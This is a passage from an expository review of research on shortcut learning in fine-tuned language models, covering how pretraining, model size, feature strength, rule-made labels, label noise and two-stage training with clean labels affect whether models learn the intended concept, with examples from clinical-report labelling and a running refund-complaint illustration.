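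Pre-training can also improve a model's test scores without protecting it from shortcuts. In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee pre-trained small versions of RoBERTa on English, on the Indian language Kannada and on artificial sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned them on English tasks. One kind of sequence contained pairs of matching numbers, nested like opening and closing brackets. Another, called Shuffle-4, consisted of blocks of four consecutive numbers in random order. A third matched English only in how often pairs of neighbouring words occur.

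In one task, the models had to decide whether a sentence answers a question. A model could do well by counting the words that the sentence and question share. Chiang and Lee tested for this by pairing each question with itself. A question doesn't answer itself, so the correct response is always no, even though all the words match.

| Pre-training data | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy when the question appears twice |
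|---|---:|---:|
| English | 84.5% | 64.8% |
| Kannada | 76.8% | 8.6% |
| Nested pairs of numbers | 79.4% | 1.0% |
| Shuffle-4 | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| Frequencies of English word pairs | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| None | 62.1% | 0.1% |

The model trained on nested pairs beat the Kannada model on the ordinary test and came within about five points of the English one, yet it almost always failed when the question appeared twice. Learning to connect distant items in a sequence apparently helps a model compare two texts but doesn't make it less likely to rely on shared words. Training on English did help. The 53.8% for word-pair frequencies is less impressive than it looks, because that model also did little better than guessing on the ordinary test.

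The repeated questions are an artificial test with only one correct answer, which favors a model inclined to say no. On a more natural test, with pairs of similarly worded questions that had either the same or different meanings, all six models scored between 42% and 44%, and English pre-training gave no advantage. These were small models pre-trained on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Warstadt and colleagues also found a strong surface bias with that amount of pre-training.

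### Model size and training length

Ordinary training sets usually contain a few counterexamples. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) studies whether larger models and longer fine-tuning make better use of them. One of its tasks is NLI, where models often decide that the second sentence follows from the first because the two share most of their words. This shortcut fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The paper cites an earlier estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the training examples contradict the shortcut.

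They measured reliance on the shortcut as a model's accuracy on pairs where shared words suggest the right answer minus its accuracy on pairs where those words suggest the wrong one. The accuracies below are medians of six runs, measured after one pass through the training data and again after six.

| Model | Passes | Ordinary validation accuracy | Shared words suggest the right answer | Shared words suggest the wrong answer |
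|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Five more passes raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the misleading pairs by 67 points but its ordinary validation accuracy by only 1.2. A team that stops training when validation accuracy levels off could therefore stop while the model still relies heavily on the shortcut. The risk is realistic because validation performance in Valdes Gonzalez's experiments typically peaked within the first pass.

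However, the difference between the two accuracies can exaggerate the improvement. For BERT-base, it fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but much of that drop came from worse performance on the easy pairs. Averaged over both groups, the model's accuracy rose only from about 50% to 53%, close to guessing. BERT-base stopped relying on shared words but, unlike the two RoBERTa models, did not learn to judge these sentences properly.

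The results were weaker in another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. After six passes, RoBERTa-large was right on only 24% of the misleading pairs. Tu and colleagues had earlier found that larger models and longer fine-tuning helped only marginally. Bandel and colleagues argue that the effect is consistent for shared words, but acknowledge that they studied only this shortcut.

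They suspect that the advantage of larger models comes from pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were 4% to 8% better than the smaller ones at predicting common kinds of sentence, but 15% to 33% better at predicting improbable ones. A model that learns better from rare text may also learn better from rare counterexamples. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only a few models and doesn't test the link directly.

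Longer training could help here because the training data included a few correctly labelled examples that contradicted the shortcut, whereas data labelled only by a heuristic rule has no examples whose labels contradict that rule.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

RoBERTa-base learned from about 30 billion words, which is little by current standards. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on OLMo-2, a family of open models pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). Facts about countries, for example, used wording such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which doesn't mention location.

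With the original sentences, the three models completed the facts correctly 92% to 94% of the time. With a sentence pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. The largest model had the largest drop, but size did help with paraphrases within the same subject, where accuracy rose from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest.

Shaib and colleagues conclude that models can rely on grammatical patterns even against the meaning of a sentence. Their main evidence is that accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% when they replaced words with antonyms while keeping the pattern. But accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when they filled the same pattern with random words, so the pattern alone was evidently not enough to keep accuracy high. The models may have relied partly on familiar wording that survived in the antonym version. The drop in accuracy with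 another subject's sentences still shows that the models tied the facts to irrelevant features of the wording or structure.

They also tested models they had not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets using reworded instructions, its accuracy was 69% for patterns they counted as familiar and 36% for unfamiliar ones. This evidence is much weaker because they counted a pattern as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so the unfamiliar group consisted of cases it had already got wrong. A similar gap would appear if some combinations of tweet and instruction were harder than others. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o's training included the dataset they took the instructions from.

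### Feature strength and naming the intended feature

Experiments in 2026 extended the two-feature design to hundreds of feature pairs, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They covered 37 features, including language, tone, the presence of code and whether a passage contains false claims. In one test, the model was fine-tuned to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. It then classified Spanish prose with the Spanish code and English code with the English prose, so it had learned to detect language rather than code.

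The researcher gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating. For two features A and B, the difference in strength S(A) − S(B) predicts how strongly the model will follow A, in log-odds, when they conflict. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted which feature the model would follow in a new pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. When emotional tone conflicted with lying, the model followed the tone even in passages where every sentence was false. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn to detect emotion instead if the two were correlated in its training data.

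A single number doesn't fully explain which feature a model picks. When the training data paired confident writing with a happy mood, the model learned to detect mood, but when the data paired it with a sad mood, the model learned to detect confidence. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. These findings are provisional. Language models wrote and checked most of the passages, an AI system ran most of the experiments, and the researcher had not reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but that the overall account was about 80% likely to be right.

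Two of the findings bear on how to choose counterexamples. First, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. If so, the percentages in MSGS and in the work of Lovering and colleagues may not apply to larger datasets. Second, across all the pairs, counterexamples of one kind corrected errors of the other kind in 69% of cases. In the refund example, adding calm complaints might not correct errors on angry messages that are not complaints. Correction consistently failed once the correlate's advantage exceeded about 12.7 in log-odds, or roughly 300,000 to 1.

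Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped. The original prompt asked the model to assign each passage to category X or Y without explaining the categories. When the prompt described the intended feature during fine-tuning, the model moved towards that feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it would otherwise have picked the other one. With a 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. Naming the feature had little effect on simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. For the company with the refund rule, defining a complaint in the prompt would take much less work than searching for counterexamples, and the company would not have to guess in advance that angry tone was the problem. But the training labels in these experiments fitted the named feature perfectly, while a definition of "complaint"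 would conflict with 160 of the company's labels.

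## Models trained on labels made by rules

In most of the two-feature experiments, the intended feature fitted every training label. But when a rule makes the labels, a model can fit them all only by copying the rule or memorising individual texts.

The easiest test is to run the rule on new texts and count how often the model agrees with it, but this cannot show whether the model has learned anything better. Take a two-class task and a rule that labels every text. Let r be the rule's accuracy, a the share of texts on which the model agrees with the rule, and w the share of their disagreements in which the model is right. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, so

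model accuracy = r + (1 − a)(2w − 1).

A test against heuristic labels measures only a. Finding w requires correct labels for at least some of the disagreements. In the refund example, the model that detects angry tone is right in 100 of its 140 disagreements with the rule, so its accuracy is 90%, compared with the rule's 84%. The model that always answers "not a complaint" is right in only 60 of its 300 disagreements, so its accuracy is 66%. If a is very close to 1, however, w hardly matters, because the model's accuracy must be close to the rule's.

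### Random errors and rule-made errors in BERT

BERT lost far more accuracy to rule-made errors in Hausa news than to random errors in English news, and Zhu and colleagues also tested whether methods designed for noisy labels could prevent this. One method adds a table after BERT's output containing p(ỹ | y), the probability that a text whose correct label is y was recorded as ỹ. The table converts BERT's predictions of the correct labels into predictions of the recorded ones. A variant learns the table during training. In a third method, co-teaching, two networks each pick the texts on which their own loss is lowest for the other to train on. The fourth, label smoothing, mixes every training label with a small equal probability for each class.

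Zhu and colleagues gave the first method the true probabilities and co-teaching the true error rate, both of which a real user would have to estimate. Even so, the best method beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than 4% with random errors and less than 1.5% with errors made by rules. Some methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and none was consistently the best. An earlier study reported a 30% gain from such techniques with an older kind of network, so BERT seems to need them much less.

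This is because BERT fits correct labels before it fits random wrong ones. With 40% random errors in English news, its accuracy on correctly labelled test texts rose to a peak, then fell as it memorised the errors. Stopping training at the peak gives most of the benefit of the special methods. At that point, the loss on each training text also indicates whether its label is wrong. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

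| Training data | Wrong labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best noise-handling method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English news, random errors | 70% | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Yorùbá news, labelling rules | 33% | 0.766 | 0.799 |
| Hausa news, labelling rules | 50% | 0.652 | 0.652 |

The Yorùbá labels had less than half the error rate of the English ones, yet their errors were much harder to detect. This also suggests why the methods fail. A table of p(ỹ | y) assigns all African news the same error probabilities, whether or not an article names a country on the rule's list. Co-teaching relies on wrong labels having a high loss, but a model that has begun to copy the rule also has a low loss on the rule's errors.

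Early stopping has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues chose the stopping point using validation texts whose labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels. This works for random errors because they rarely change which of two models scores higher. But when the same rule labels both sets of texts, the model that copies the rule most closely tends to score highest, so training may continue for too long. This may explain some of the accuracy lost in Hausa and Yorùbá.

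### Random errors in larger models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) repeats the random-error experiment with models that generate text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. With 40% flipped, accuracy at classifying the sentiment of reviews fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2. Qwen2 had learned very little, since guessing would give about 50%. Robustness to random errors therefore depends on the model and the training procedure, although in theory two-class labels with 40% random errors still favour the right answers.

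Individual results are weak evidence, because scores did not always fall as more labels were made wrong. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the sentiment labels flipped than with none, and in a question-answering task it scored 52 with 30% of the answers wrong but 74 with 40%. The paper concludes that wrong labels do more damage than typing or grammatical errors, but the amounts of noise are hard to compare. Changing one character in a tenth of the words leaves a review readable, while flipping 40% of two-class labels removes most of the information in them.

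The researchers also compared each model, layer by layer, with a copy fine-tuned on correct labels. The early layers usually stayed similar, and the largest differences were in later layers, which held more information about the task. These later layers differed somewhat even on texts for which both copies gave the same answer. Because the labels were flipped at random, there was no rule for the models to learn, so the experiment cannot show where a model would store one.

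### How much of its rules a model remembers

Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022), in *SepLL*, tried to separate what a rule reveals about the class from what is peculiar to the rule. Their model, SepLL, uses RoBERTa to represent a text x, and two small networks then read this representation. One gives a score t(x) to each class, and the other gives a score u(x) to each rule. The combined score for rule j is

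sⱼ(x) = t_c(x) + uⱼ(x),

where c is the class that rule j votes for. Training adjusts the networks so that the combined scores predict which rules match each text. To classify a new text, SepLL uses only the class scores t(x), although it never trained on class labels directly.

Suppose the company had several rules for complaints, based on "refund", "broken" and "still waiting". The rule scores could come to depend on the individual words, and the class score on what the matching messages have in common. This division isn't guaranteed, because the rule scores alone could predict every match. To discourage that, Stephan and colleagues penalise large weights in the rule network and add invented matches. When one rule for a class matches a text, they sometimes record other rules for that class as matching too. A company with only one rule for complaints would gain nothing from the invented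 matches.

SepLL was tested on eight tasks from WRENCH, a public benchmark for heuristic labels. The table gives accuracy for five of these tasks and the F1 score for the last, which is to decide whether a sentence describes two people as married.

| Task | Rules | Majority vote of the rules | RoBERTa trained on the vote | SepLL | RoBERTa trained on correct labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
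| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 15 | 70.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 9 | 71.0 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| News topics | 9 | 63.8 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 91.4 |
| Types of question | 68 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 81.3 | 96.7 |
| Relations between nouns | 164 | 77.3 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 93.2 |
| Married couples | 9 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 43.2 | – |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved greatly on the rules in the sentiment and news tasks, much less in the question and relation tasks, and not at all in the task about married couples. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' improvement, because the vote picks a label at random when no rule matches. On Yelp, no rule matched 611 of the 3,800 test reviews. If half of the guesses on those reviews were right, the vote was right on about 74% of the reviews that a rule did match. SepLL was right on about 91% of the matched reviews, so it must have corrected at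 least two thirds of the rules' errors. It was also right on 91% of the reviews that no rule matched, and copying the rules could not have produced either result.

The results on the other tasks were less favourable. On news topics, SepLL's accuracy was 88% for articles that matched one rule and 77% for those that matched none. On married couples, its F1 score was 50 for sentences that matched one rule and 22 for those that matched none, which made up most of the test set. All of the models also had correctly labelled validation texts, which a company with only heuristic labels would not have.

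Stephan and colleagues then measured how well SepLL could predict which rules match a test text. It was right for 93.2% of all pairs of texts and rules, and they concluded that it had memorised the rules. But most rules match few texts, and the paper's counts imply that always answering "no match" would have been right for 92.5% of the pairs. Predicting matches from the class scores alone gave an average F1 score of 88.5%, and they took this as a sign that the class scores also still contained much information about the rules. However, if the F1 score weights matches and non-matches by their numbers, always answering "no match" would give the same score to two decimal places on six of the eight tasks, so on those tasks the score is no evidence that the class scores contain any information about the rules.

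The predicted probabilities are more informative. On question types, SepLL typically gave a matching rule a probability of about 35%, compared with 1.5% for an even guess among the 68 rules. On relations between nouns, the figures were about 30% and 0.6%. SepLL had therefore learned a good deal about the individual rules in these two tasks, as its training required. Apart from the married-couples task, these are also the tasks in which ordinary RoBERTa improved least on the vote. RoBERTa may copy many narrow rules more easily than it learns the distinction behind them, although nobody directly measured how well it had memorized the rules.

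Labels can also come from a small model instead of a rule. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of work with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which fine-tuned large models on labels from much smaller ones. The large models were consistently more accurate than the small models that labelled their training data. When GPT-4 was fine-tuned on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, with an extra training term that rewarded confidence, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. A small model's errors are probably harder to copy than a keyword rule's, because no single word predicts them exactly. They can still be systematic, as in the case Liu, Dong and Lei analysed in 2025.

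### Medical reports and notes

Medical researchers have used labels made by rules because correct ones take up doctors' time. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on radiologists' chest X-ray reports, using labels from an existing program called CheXpert. CheXpert searches each report for words associated with 14 observations, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, then applies grammatical rules to determine whether the report describes each one as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers tested the model on radiologist-labelled reports from a different institution. Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning*, did much the same with a German rule-based program and a German version of BERT.

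Two other groups used simpler rules. Shen, Schutte and colleagues (2022), in *Classifying the lifestyle status for Alzheimer's disease from clinical notes*, searched for keywords such as "active" and "inactive" and checked the five preceding words for a negation. They classified sentences about diet with similar rules. Agnikula Kshatriya, Sagheb and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of asthma control factor in clinical notes*, searched for combinations of words such as "reviewed" and "inhaler" to find out whether clinicians had taught patients to use an inhaler or reviewed how they used it.

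| Task | Texts with heuristic labels | Test texts labelled by people | F1 of the rules | F1 of BERT trained on their labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Observations in English X-ray reports | 190,460 | 687 | 0.743 | 0.755 |
| Negated observations in German X-ray reports | 66,071 | 78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Physical activity | 12,086 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Diet | 886 | 88 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Inhaler technique | 27,363 | 315 | 0.837 | 0.853 |

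The results for X-ray reports are close to what copying would produce. On held-out reports labeled by CheXpert, which also produced the training labels, the English BERT model scored 0.977. Against the radiologists' labels it scored 0.755, barely above CheXpert's 0.743, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The reports behind the 0.977 and the 0.755 come from different institutions, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how radiologists write. The similarity to CheXpert is clearer in the count of individual labels. Of the 9,618 labels across the 687 test reports, BERT got only eight more right than CheXpert did.

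Smit and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data instead of the usual two to four because this slightly raised the score on held-out reports. CheXpert had labeled those reports too, so this choice encouraged the model to copy CheXpert. The German model did about as well on average as the rule-based program it learned from, matching it on finding mentions (0.91 for both) and on negation, and scoring 0.52 against 0.51 on uncertainty. The test set had only 78 reports, so a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

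The English model and CheXpert scored equally but sometimes gave different answers. The model recognised "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which CheXpert missed. It also correctly interpreted "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as ruling out a fracture, while CheXpert's negation rules did not cover that wording. Both failed to recognise a "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, and both counted a tube as present when the report described its removal. BERT could sometimes extend the rules to new wording, perhaps thanks to pre-training, but new mistakes offset these gains. In one report, it apparently took "and/or" as a sign of uncertainty.

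Expert labels helped more. When Smit and colleagues continued training on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, with a quarter held out for validation, the score rose to 0.775. It reached 0.798 when they also started from a BERT model pre-trained on medical text and added paraphrases made by translating the reports into German and back. One radiologist scored 0.805 when judged against another. Wollek and colleagues also continued training on about 1,000 expert-labelled reports, and their model improved from 0.82 to 0.89 on negation and from 0.52 to 0.61 on uncertainty. On a larger dataset about collapsed lungs, however, the final model detected 97.2% of the cases, compared with 99.7% for the rule-based program, though it raised fewer false alarms.

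On physical activity, where the gain was large, many of BERT's improvements instead came from sentences in which the relevant term fell outside the rule's five-word window. The rule's scores imply that it gave no answer for about 80 of the 200 test sentences and was right on nearly nine in ten of the others. The gain didn't require pre-training, since two simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases also scored 0.89 when Shen and colleagues trained them on the same labels. The best version of BERT, with extra pre-training on medical text and terminology, reached 0.92.

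That version had trouble with negations that the rule handled correctly. It misclassified a sentence describing a patient as "physically active without doing any aerobic exercise" outside a rehabilitation programme. A rule that looks only at the words before "active" would ignore "without", but the model had probably learned that sentences containing a negation tend to have the label "inactive", whatever the negation applies to. On diet, another version of BERT made a similar mistake when a note said that a patient on a normal diet "needn't worry" about calcium. If this explanation is right, these are real examples of a model learning something that correlates with the label, a negation anywhere in the sentence, rather than the rule or the target concept.

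The inhaler study is a more direct test of copying because the researchers also trained BERT on 724 notes that a physician had labelled. In one test sentence, a clinician reviewed a patient's medications and discussed putting a green sticker on one of them, for a daily inhaler. The sentence contains the rule's keywords but has nothing to do with inhaler technique. The rule and both versions of BERT trained on its labels got it wrong, while both versions trained on the physician's labels got it right. In another note, a clinician "did some training" on using a spacer, a tube that fits onto an inhaler. The rule and both models trained on its labels missed this, but one of the models trained on the physician's labels recognised it.

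Agnikula Kshatriya and colleagues suggest that the heuristic labels biased the models towards explicit keywords. Their examples support this, but they give only a few, chosen for illustration. The models also identified "Reinforced spacer use", which the rule missed. Overall, the models and the rule performed almost the same. The reported scores are consistent with a test set in which 38 notes mentioned inhaler technique, of which the rule found 31, BERT 32, and a version of BERT pre-trained on clinical text 33.

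### Better than the rule, but still wrong

In these studies, models trained on heuristic labels usually matched or beat the rule. By the formula at the start of this section, a model beats a two-class rule if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. A correlate can easily meet this condition, as angry tone does in the refund example, where it is right in 100 of 140 disagreements. Beating the rule is even easier when the rule often gives no answer, because any sensible guess on the texts it leaves unlabeled counts as an improvement.

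One way to keep a model from copying the rule is to hide the rule's keywords during training. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues did this by deleting the hashtags they had used to collect complaints. The refund table shows how far this helps. Suppose the company removes the word "refund" from every message but keeps the heuristic labels, and the model can recognise both tone and complaints.

| Kind of message | Number | Heuristic label is "complaint" |
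|---|---:|---:|
| Angry complaint | 290 | 74% |
| Calm complaint | 50 | 50% |
| Angry, not a complaint | 50 | 70% |
| Calm, not a complaint | 610 | 4% |

The model that best fits these labels calls every angry message a complaint, so it is wrong about every angry message that isn't one. Its accuracy is still well above the rule's 84%. The labels for calm complaints are evenly split, and depending on how the model classifies those messages, its accuracy is between 90% and 95%. Hiding the keyword has stopped the model from copying the rule but made it rely on tone.

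BERT may still copy the rule when the word is hidden. Its pre-training consists partly of predicting missing words, so it might infer "refund" from the rest of "How long does a … usually take?" Hiding the word also removes useful evidence. Of the 300 messages that contain "refund", 240 are complaints, so a model that had learned the target concept would take the word into account.

The company could find out whether its model beats the rule by correctly labelling only the messages on which the two disagree, which would save a lot of work. For the model that detects angry tone, it would read 140 messages and find 40 of the model's mistakes. But the model makes another 60 mistakes on messages where it agrees with the rule, such as calm complaints that never mention a refund, and the company would find these only by checking those messages too. The mistake on "mildly enlarged heart" was likewise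 found because radiologists had labelled every report in the test set, including those on which the rule and the model agreed.

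## Training on heuristic labels, then on correct labels

The chest X-ray models improved after further training on about 1,000 expert-labelled reports. But training on the expert labels alone might have worked as well, which would have made the heuristic labels unnecessary. It is also unclear whether the gain came mainly from reports where the expert and heuristic labels differed.

Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (2025), covers both the earlier experiments on BERT with random label errors and experiments on labelling rules that Zhu and four colleagues first published in 2023.

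### The procedure and its comparisons

In the first stage, researchers use rules to label a large set of texts, typically thousands, and fine-tune a pre-trained model such as RoBERTa on these labels. In the second stage, they continue fine-tuning the same model on a small clean set, which people have labelled carefully and which may contain only a few dozen texts.

Three models are needed to separate the contributions of the two stages:

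| Model | Starting weights | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic only | Pre-trained | Heuristic | A₁ |
| Two-stage | Heuristic-only model | Clean | A₂ |
| Clean only | Pre-trained | Clean | A_c |

The gain from the second stage is A₂ − A₁, and the gain from the heuristic labels is A₂ − A_c. The gain from the second stage can be large even when the heuristic labels add nothing. In that case, training on the clean labels alone would have worked just as well, and the company didn't need to write rules.

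Zhu also found the two-stage procedure highly competitive with methods designed specifically for noisy labels, and it has no settings beyond those of ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu had earlier helped to develop one of these specialised methods, Meta Self-Refinement, which keeps adjusting the training labels to improve the model's performance on a clean set. When it came out, it had the best results on several tasks in WRENCH, the benchmark on which SepLL was tested.

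### Choosing a model with clean labels, or training on them

Even when they train only on heuristic labels, most specialised methods use clean labels to choose which version of the model to keep, because its accuracy changes during training. Noisy validation labels are unreliable for this choice when the errors come from rules, and Zhu found that stopping at the right time then requires at least a small clean validation set.

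The 2023 experiments showed that specialised methods relied heavily on such clean validation labels for their success. Training directly on these labels made much better use of them. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the specialised methods lost most of their advantage, even with only five clean labels per class.

A simple calculation suggests why clean labels are more useful for training a model than for choosing between versions of it. Suppose the company saves 20 versions of its model during training and picks the one that does best on 50 clean labels. The clean labels affect the final model only through this choice, which conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, while the labels themselves can contain up to 50 bits if there are two classes. Doubling the number of clean labels makes the choice more reliable but doesn't raise the 4.3-bit limit.

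In the refund example, suppose one saved version has copied the rule and another has learned to detect angry tone, and the second is right in 100 of the 140 cases where they disagree. A random sample of 50 clean labels would include about seven of those cases, and the second version would score higher about five times in six, so 50 labels are usually enough to pick the better version. But if no saved version has learned to recognise complaints, validation can't produce one that has, whereas training on the clean labels might.

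Training on every clean label leaves none for deciding when to stop the second stage. One solution is to fix the length of training in advance. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained for 6,000 steps whenever they used clean labels for training, as in the 2023 experiments. They also used the same clean labels to decide when to stop the first stage.

### When the heuristic labels still help

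Zhang and colleagues report that in the 2023 experiments, on many standard datasets, a model trained on only 50 clean labels could match or beat some methods that use heuristic labels. If a few clean labels are enough, writing rules to produce heuristic labels may not be worth the effort. They reproduced the results, then asked whether the datasets were too easy.

They measured the number of clean labels at which a clean-only model catches up with the better of the other two, which they call the crossover point. On existing datasets, including news topics, film reviews and types of question, it was below 200 for four of the six. The four had far fewer classes than most of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues then added:

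| Task | Classes | Texts with heuristic labels | Clean labels needed to catch up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers' intentions in online banking queries | 77 | 9,003 | Over 1,000 |
| Product categories of Amazon reviews | 31 | 131,781 | Over 1,000 |
| Unfair terms in online contracts | 9 | 5,469 | Not reached with 200 |

Part of the difference comes from the number of classes. If the classes are equally common, 200 labels provide 100 examples per class in a two-class task, while 1,000 labels provide only about 13 per class in the banking task. The clean-only model may not need more labels per class in the harder tasks. But the company pays for the total, and even five clean labels per class would mean 385 labels in the banking task, where a clean-only model would still be behind.

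In the contracts, more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so a typical sample of 200 would contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Zhang and colleagues scored models by their average F1 over the classes, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Even with all 200 clean labels, the two-stage model stayed 5% ahead of the clean-only model. An author with legal training wrote the rules, so the heuristic labels could supply examples of rare classes that a small random sample would mostly miss.

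The crossover points slightly overstate how much labelling the rules save, because they count only the clean validation labels. Zhang and colleagues also looked at correctly labelled examples when they wrote new rules, 250 for the Amazon reviews and 24 for the contracts. But giving the clean-only model another 250 labels would not close a gap that persists beyond 1,000.

Better rules can also make the first stage more useful. In a task about relations between chemicals and proteins, the original rules searched for keywords. Zhang and colleagues added a check of the distance between the two names in the text and made some smaller changes, and the crossover point rose. A keyword such as "inhibits" is stronger evidence of a relation when the chemical and the protein are close to it, so the new rules probably matched the target concept more closely.

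Zhang and colleagues tried two more complicated methods. COSINE continues training a model on its own confident predictions, and ARS2 selects examples whose labels seem reliable. Neither consistently improved on a majority vote followed by ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with the 2023 finding about specialised methods, though the two groups disagree about how often heuristic labels are worth having.

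The second stage can improve a model by teaching distinctions that the heuristic labels left out, without correcting a bias. For one set of requests to a voice assistant, Zhang and colleagues had rules for 18 broad intentions but wanted to distinguish 60 narrow ones. They used the rules to choose the broad intention, then picked one of its narrow intentions at random. If a broad intention covers four equally common narrow ones, a heuristic label can be right at most a quarter of the time on average. The clean labels would then mainly teach the model to distinguish the narrow intentions within each broad one.

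### Does more pre-training steer models away from the rule?

Zhu and colleagues ran two further analyses to find out why the two-stage procedure works. In one, they repeated the procedure on models with different amounts of pre-training. Models with more pre-training did better. The researchers inferred that these models were more likely to learn general linguistic correlations from the heuristic labels, rather than the simple rules that had produced them.

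The MSGS experiments make this plausible, since models pre-trained on more text needed fewer counterexamples before they favoured grammar over surface features. But higher accuracy alone does not show what the model learned from the heuristic labels, because more pre-training could also help it learn from the clean set. If more pre-training raised both A₂ and A_c by ten points, the heuristic labels would be contributing no more than before.

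A rise in A₁ would be better evidence because A₁ is measured before the second stage, but it would not show which property of the text replaced the rule. Angry tone is also a general linguistic property, so more pre-training could lead a model to use tone instead of the rule, which would raise its accuracy without teaching it what a complaint is.

Zhu's thesis also reports that pre-trained models can quickly fit the wrong labels that rules produce, often faster than the correct ones. If pre-training reliably made models ignore simple rules, they should fit the wrong labels more slowly than the correct ones. The findings are compatible if the model learns both the rule and more general properties in the first stage. The clean labels would then change how much it relies on each, which could take far fewer examples than learning to recognise a complaint from scratch.

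The researchers could test this explanation by measuring how well each model predicts the rule's output on new texts, before and after the second stage. The informative texts are the ones the rule mislabels. In the refund example, a model that answers "complaint" on all 60 messages that mention a refund without complaining has probably copied the rule. If it gives that answer only on the 35 angry ones, it is more likely to have learned tone.

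### Clean examples that agree or disagree with the rule

Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of clean examples whose correct label matched the heuristic label. The second stage was less effective when this share was very high. They inferred that contradicting examples help by correcting the bias that the model acquired in the first stage.

The experiment measures the final model's accuracy. That a bias disappeared is an interpretation, and the refund table shows why accuracy is not enough to establish it. Suppose the company builds clean sets that differ in how often the rule agrees with the correct label, drawing at random from the 840 messages that the rule labels correctly and, separately, from the 160 that it labels wrongly. The table gives the share of each clean set that each of four possible explanations would fit.

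| Clean labels that agree with the rule | "Refund" means complaint | "Refund" means no complaint | Angry means complaint | Target concept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 84% (a random sample) | 84% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 79% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 63% | 100% |

When every clean label agrees with the rule, the second stage provides no evidence against it. The rule fits the clean set as well as the target concept does, and it fits the other heuristic labels better. More training on these clean labels may only make the model more confident in the rule.

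At the other extreme, every clean label contradicts the rule. With two classes, the correct label is then always the opposite of the heuristic one, so the model can fit the whole clean set by reversing the rule and labeling a message a complaint if it does not contain "refund". The reversed rule would be right on only 16% of all messages. The clean set is strong evidence against the original rule, but it doesn't distinguish the target concept from the reversed rule.

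An even split largely avoids both problems. About 43% of the messages with "refund" are then complaints, compared with 47% of those without it, so the word barely predicts the label. Angry tone still matches 79% of the clean labels. A model that learned both cues in the first stage could therefore stop using the keyword and keep using tone. If it ended up relying on tone alone, its accuracy would rise from 84% to 90% on all 1,000 messages and from 0% to 63% on contradicting examples, which would look like successful correction.

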